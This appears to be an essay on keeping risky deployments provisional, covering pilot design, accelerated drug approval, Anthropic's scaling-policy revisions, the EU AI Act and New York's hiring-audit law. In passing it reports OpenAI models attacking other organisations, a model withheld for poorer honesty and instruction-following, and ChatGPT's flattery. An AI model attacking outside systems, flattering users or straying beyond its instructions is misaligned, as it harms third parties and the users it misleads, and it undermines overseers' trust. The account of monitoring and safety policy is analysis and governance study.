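Clinical trials provide some of the best evidence that unproven claims can be flagged. Since about 2000, researchers have had to register large trials in the United States publicly and declare beforehand which outcome will decide whether the treatment works. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease that one US institute had funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things changed over the same period, and perhaps the easy discoveries had run out. But the drop is what one would expect if researchers could previously pick whichever outcome looked best. This supports writing down, before a test, which result would refute the claim.

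Evidence grades seem to restrain people less. Paul Alexander and colleagues (2014) found 289 strong recommendations in World Health Organization guidelines that used the GRADE system, and more than half rested on evidence that the panels themselves had rated low or very low. A strong recommendation based on weak evidence can be reasonable, for instance when a patient will probably die without treatment, but such cases should be exceptions.

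A flag can make the person making the claim behave worse. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers discounted the advice, but not enough, and ended up further from the true value than without the disclosure. A developer who has warned that a model "may be less accurate for some groups" might likewise feel free to release it.

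The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that, months before the company's models attacked other organisations, two employees emailed executives to warn that it was not monitoring new models properly during tests. A longer version in DT Next, under the same title, adds that executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible. It also includes the company's statement that it takes such concerns seriously. Under the new system of dissent reports, someone would at least have to answer such a warning in writing.

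OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company now uses safety cases and that its new requirements slow its releases. OpenAI had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because it did worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions. This decision shows that test results can stop a release, but it doesn't show that safety cases can.

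David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches before he resigned. According to The Business Times' *'Time for trial and error is over'*, he wrote in October that the company was still not taking as much care as he thought necessary. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Robinson is only one critic, but he remained concerned despite knowing the reports better than almost anyone.

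Another objection is that flags shift responsibility to people who can't act on them. Many chatbots display a notice that answers may be wrong and should be checked, but people often ask because they can't check for themselves. A company building a product on a frontier model has a similar problem. Barrett and colleagues point out that to write its own safety case, the company would need the developer's safety case for the model, which developers don't currently provide. The company can read a list of the model's limitations but can't tell how they affect its product.

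The people a system judges may never see a flag. A welfare applicant in Amsterdam could not have opted out of the model's scoring, however honest the claim record was. This is a reason to address the record to a named owner inside the organisation, who can delay a pilot or order a new test, and to use warnings to users as a supplement.

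## How can a deployment be kept provisional until the evidence is in?

A claim record can state what would refute a claim, but someone still has to look for that evidence and act on it. Before starting a provisional deployment, an organisation commits to doing both. It limits whom the technique affects, monitors the results, and arranges for its use to end unless further evidence arrives, so anyone who wants to continue has to argue for it.

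### The parts of a provisional deployment

Suppose the benefits office wants to try its reweighted model on real applicants. Its plan could look like this.

| Part | What the office decides |
|---|---|
| Limited population | The model screens a random half of new applications in one district |
| Comparison group | Caseworkers screen the other half as before |
| Outcome monitoring | The office counts wrong flags in each group, and checks some unflagged applications at random |
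| Stopping rule | The pilot stops if, at a scheduled review, one group's rate of wrong flags is higher than chance would explain |
| Way back | Caseworkers can take over all applications within a day |
| End date | Use ends after 12 months unless a named official renews it in writing |

The comparison group helps the office tell what the model caused. If wrong flags rise during the pilot, the cause may be the model or a new benefit rule that confuses honest applicants. A new rule affects both halves, so the difference between them mostly reflects the model's effect.

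The stopping rule is best set before the results arrive. By the time they do, staff have spent a year on the model, and almost any bad result can look like a reason for more work. When Amsterdam's model did badly, the manager of its pilot asked for another 12 months to improve it. That request may have been reasonable, but someone can nearly always make a reasonable case for more time.

A benefits office can lose the ability to return to its old process while a pilot is running. If it lets half its caseworkers go, too few will remain to take over when the model fails, so it has to keep paying staff it hopes not to need. Returning to the old process also doesn't compensate people the model has already harmed. An applicant who lost three months of benefits because of a wrong flag needs a separate remedy, such as payment of the missed benefits.

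In the decision model described earlier, deploying to a small population reduces the monthly harm, monitoring raises the detection rate, and being able to reverse the deployment can lower the lasting loss.

### How many cases a pilot needs

Suppose the model wrongly flags 15% of applicants in one group and 10% in another. The office wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, which statisticians call 80% power. It also accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, the number of people it needs in each group is roughly

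$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 15% and 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175/0.0025, or about 680 people, and smaller gaps require far more.

| Wrong flags in the two groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | About 200 |
| 15% and 10% | About 680 |
| 12.5% and 10% | About 2,500 |
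| 11% and 10% | About 14,700 |

Small groups are the main difficulty. If the model screens 500 applications a month and 5% come from the smaller group, reaching 680 people from that group at 25 a month would take over two years. Adding more people from the larger group helps only up to a point, because even if the office knew the larger group's rate exactly, it would need about 400 people from the smaller one, which would take 16 months.

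If the smaller group were wrongly flagged one and a half times as often as the larger group, the pilot would have only about a one in three chance of detecting it after four months, and about a 70% chance after the 12 months in the plan above. The office could improve these odds by running the pilot for longer or putting more of the smaller group through it, but that group would then bear more of the experiment's risk.

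Checking the results every month and stopping at the first significant gap also raises the risk of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the risk is about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%. One standard correction for five checks uses a level of about 1.6% each time, which brings the total risk back to 5% but requires a somewhat larger sample. The office may not want to correct fully, because a false alarm delays a fair model, whereas a missed gap harms applicants. Similarly, drug trials often require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for success.

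### Checking the cases that nobody flagged

The office investigates the people its model flags, so it discovers many of the wrong flags. It learns nothing about fraud among the people the model does not flag, but random checks can supply this information.

Suppose the model flags 1,500 of 10,000 applicants, and investigators confirm fraud in 675 cases. The office then investigates 400 of the other 8,500 at random and finds 12 cases of fraud, or 3%. That suggests the model missed about 255 cases in total and catches about 73% of the fraud. The true number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from 130 to 440, but the office would have no estimate without the random checks.

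The checks can also reveal a difference between groups that the records of flagged applicants could not show. If the 400 people were split equally between two groups and 10 of the 12 cases were in one of them, far more fraud would be going undetected in that group.

Random checks become more valuable if the office trains its next model on the results of this one. Suppose the current model never flags self-employed applicants. The records will then contain no fraud by self-employed people, and the next model may learn to treat them as safe. Random checks keep adding cases from this group to the data.

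However, the office has investigated 388 honest people whom nobody suspected. A full investigation is a serious burden, and a lighter check of their documents might be enough for most of them. A chatbot developer could have reviewers read a random sample of the answers its filter let through, though users would need to know that strangers may read their conversations. Finding rare failures would again take a very large sample.

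### Accelerated drug approval

The United States has approved some drugs on provisional evidence since 1992. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) studied the outcomes for cancer drugs in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*. A company first shows that its drug improves a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. In cancer, the surrogate may be how much a tumour shrinks or how long it stays stable. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can then approve the drug if it treats an unmet medical need, and the company must run a further trial to confirm the benefit.

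Liu and colleagues' *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (Maestro Database, 2024) covers 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. In confirmatory trials, 19 drugs (41%) did not improve survival or quality of life, 20 (43%) had a confirmed benefit, and 7 (15%) had no results yet.

A success rate of 43% could be acceptable. Patients with no other treatment may want to take those odds, and waiting for proof would have delayed the 20 drugs that helped. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that 10 of the 46 approvals (22%) had ended in withdrawal. At least 9 of the 19 drugs that had failed to show a benefit therefore kept their approval, which is more worrying than the success rate.

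Many provisional approvals also became permanent without the missing evidence. Over a longer period, Liu and colleagues counted 48 conversions to regular approval, 29 of which (60%) relied on surrogate measures. Some surrogates may be good enough to justify conversion, but a second surrogate result does not show that patients live longer or feel better.

The study used only the confirmatory trials, so it may have missed benefits that other large studies found, according to Healio's *‘Substantial uncertainty’ about clinical value of most accelerated approval cancer drugs* (2024). But according to OncLive, relying on published results could have made the drugs look better than they are.

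Confirmatory trials were often slow. The 7 drugs without results were still in trials after a median of 6.3 years. Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) points out that a company has little reason to hurry, since it can charge high prices in the meantime. If doctors can already prescribe the drug, patients also have less reason to join a trial in which they might not get it.

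The time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years for drugs approved in 2013 to 3.6 years for those approved in 2017. Some of this improvement may not be real, because the figures come from a study published in 2024, too early to include slower withdrawals of the drugs approved in 2017.

A law Congress passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the FDA can now withdraw a drug more quickly when the company doesn't meet its commitments. All 46 approvals came before these changes, so their results can't show whether the changes work. Edward Cliff, a co-author of the study, also wants the FDA to ensure that confirmatory trials are large enough to measure outcomes that matter to patients.

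Like the benefits office's plan, accelerated approval had a limited population and a promise of monitoring, but it had no end date, so a drug stayed on the market until someone acted to remove it. If approvals had expired after, say, six years, companies would have had a strong reason to finish their trials, though some patients might have lost a useful drug because its trial was late.

### Widening use as evidence accumulates

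The economist Charles Manski has criticised the choice between full approval and none. In 2009 he proposed that regulators allow limited sales of a new drug while its trials are still running, raise the limit if the results are good, and make a final decision only once the trials have measured the outcomes that matter.

Manski's work on such choices often uses regret, which is how much worse a decision turns out than the best one would have been. In the earlier decision model, a technique did 10 units of good a month if it worked and 60 units of harm if it didn't. If the office uses it on a share $s$ of cases, the regret is $10(1-s)$ if it works and $60s$ if it fails. The larger of these two numbers is as small as possible when they are equal:

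$$10(1-s)=60s \quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\tfrac{10}{70}\approx 14\%$$

The regret is then at most 8.6 units a month, compared with 10 for waiting and 60 for full use. If monitoring later shows that the harm can't exceed 20 units, the best share rises to a third. If monitoring rules out any harm, the office should use the technique on everyone.

This rule doesn't require anyone to guess how likely the technique is to work, which is useful when nobody knows. But it gives the same answer whether the technique is 70% or 5% likely to work, so an office with any real evidence about the odds should probably use that too. The rule also treats similar people differently, though a lottery at least gives them the same chance beforehand.

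A small share also slows monitoring. If 14% of 500 monthly applications go through the model, a group that makes up 5% of applicants supplies only three or four cases a month. The office would need years to find a serious gap, so it may have to accept more risk than the formula suggests in order to learn anything.

### Anthropic's if-then commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 consisted mainly of if-then commitments about AI models that did not exist yet. If a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The company also pledged not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

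The first version grouped requirements into AI Safety Levels. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 for later, because nobody knew what safeguards such models would need. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company promised to define level 4, including tests that would warn of it, before training a level 3 model.

Some of the methods that the policy relied on did not exist. Tests were supposed to leave a safety margin by showing that a model was approaching a dangerous ability well before further training produced it. The first version set this margin at a sixfold increase in the scale of training. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin, and that its techniques could not estimate such margins with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). The second version, published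 that month, replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the danger level.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped the promise to define each level in advance. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Obsolete objected that the company had not published the warning tests for level 4 it had originally promised. Anthropic replied that the policy did define level 4 capability thresholds and that it had a set process for changes, which required board approval. Its reply answers the charge that it could change the policy at will, but the company's own directors still approved the changes.

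Anthropic made a larger change to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Under the May 2025 version, the company could deploy a model only if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place, though the policy allowed interim measures. The third version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

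Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. One was that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold. Models did well on quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not prove it was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

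Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to meet alone. RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

The policy did achieve some of its aims. Anthropic says it led the company to build filters for content about biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. These successes mostly concerned level 3, which the first version had described in detail and which turned out to be affordable. The commitments Anthropic gave up were mainly those that nobody had yet worked out how to meet.

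The rewrite added public safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. The goals are not binding, but at least one seems to have had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways past its filters, almost three months early. But Anthropic graded this result itself and had chosen a goal it thought it could reach.

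Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still commits the company to delaying models in some situations, but these depend on its competitors. If there is clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. In other situations it would "strongly consider" a pause.

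The argument for these conditions is that if one company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. That could well be true, but every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them has to stop. Anthropic gave up an unconditional promise because it expected this problem, although according to the policy "this situation has not yet arisen".

The new version was soon tested too, over its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects a doubling in the normal rate at which AI capabilities improve, plausibly because of that automation. If a normal year multiplied the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81.

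*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how hard it was to measure this speed-up. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold of 2 by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations thought it more likely that it had not. The estimate was so close to the threshold that a small change in method could decide whether the rule applied.

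On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". Acting on expectations makes sense when evidence arrives late, because the research that produces a faster trend is over by the time the trend is visible. But Zinner points out that outsiders can't assess the decision, since Anthropic has not published enough of the forecasts behind it.

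Meeting the threshold called for measures such as more complete records of AI development and systematic tests of model behaviour, but it did not automatically stop anything. Anthropic nevertheless announced on 30 November that it was postponing the main training of its next model from November to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and the model's behaviour, and will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by then.

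Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it must wait 14 days before using a new leading model to make the next generation more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Two weeks might be enough to find a failure like ChatGPT's flattery, which became obvious within days of public use, but the harm from the heart drugs took months to show.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the industry needs to slow down, but still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Critics are not convinced that Anthropic can be trusted to set its own pace. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people have signed a statement about the risks the company is taking. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes their newsletter, led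 the statement. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

The delay is some evidence that a company can act cautiously without a binding rule. But nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the improvements are "good enough" by January, because it hasn't said what result would satisfy it. A workable if-then commitment probably has to name a measurement the company can already make and a response it can already carry out, and to expire if the company loses either ability.

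### Laws that depend on missing methods

The European Union ran into a similar problem with its AI Act. The Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. It requires developers of these systems to manage risks, examine their data for bias and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. European standards bodies were supposed to turn these requirements into procedures a company could follow. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching requirement.

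The standards were late. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that the duties start once the standards and other support were available, or on fixed final dates if these took too long. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for uses such as hiring and benefits from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

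There is a good case for some delay, because without a standard each company would choose its own fairness metric. But a standard can't settle which metric is right, so waiting will not remove this problem. Meanwhile, the people these systems judge wait another 12 to 16 months for the protections. The delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption, because developers of systems on the market before the duties begin are largely exempt until they change those systems significantly.

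The EU could have separated duties that need a standard from those that don't. A benefits office doesn't need a standard to name someone responsible for its model, keep records of its decisions, or count how many people in each group it wrongly flags. These records would also help the people writing the standards.

New York City started by requiring disclosure. Under Local Law 144, employers who use automated hiring tools must get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The city has enforced the law since July 2023 and can fine employers who break it.

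The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids very unreliable figures, but the audit then doesn't show candidates from those groups how the tool treats them.

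In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published a review of the law's first two years. The review called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the reviewers examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city had found one.

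According to the comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post an audit. Candidates who don't know that a tool screened them are also unlikely to complain. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers in the city and found published audits for only 18. Many of the others may not have used a tool the law covers, but an outsider couldn't tell them from employers that were ignoring the law.

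The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees, which could provide evidence about outcomes the audits don't measure. Cunningham and Witt (2026) write that Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, and that it also prohibits using AI to discriminate. But an Illinois regulator still has to find out which employers use such tools before it can test what the tools do.
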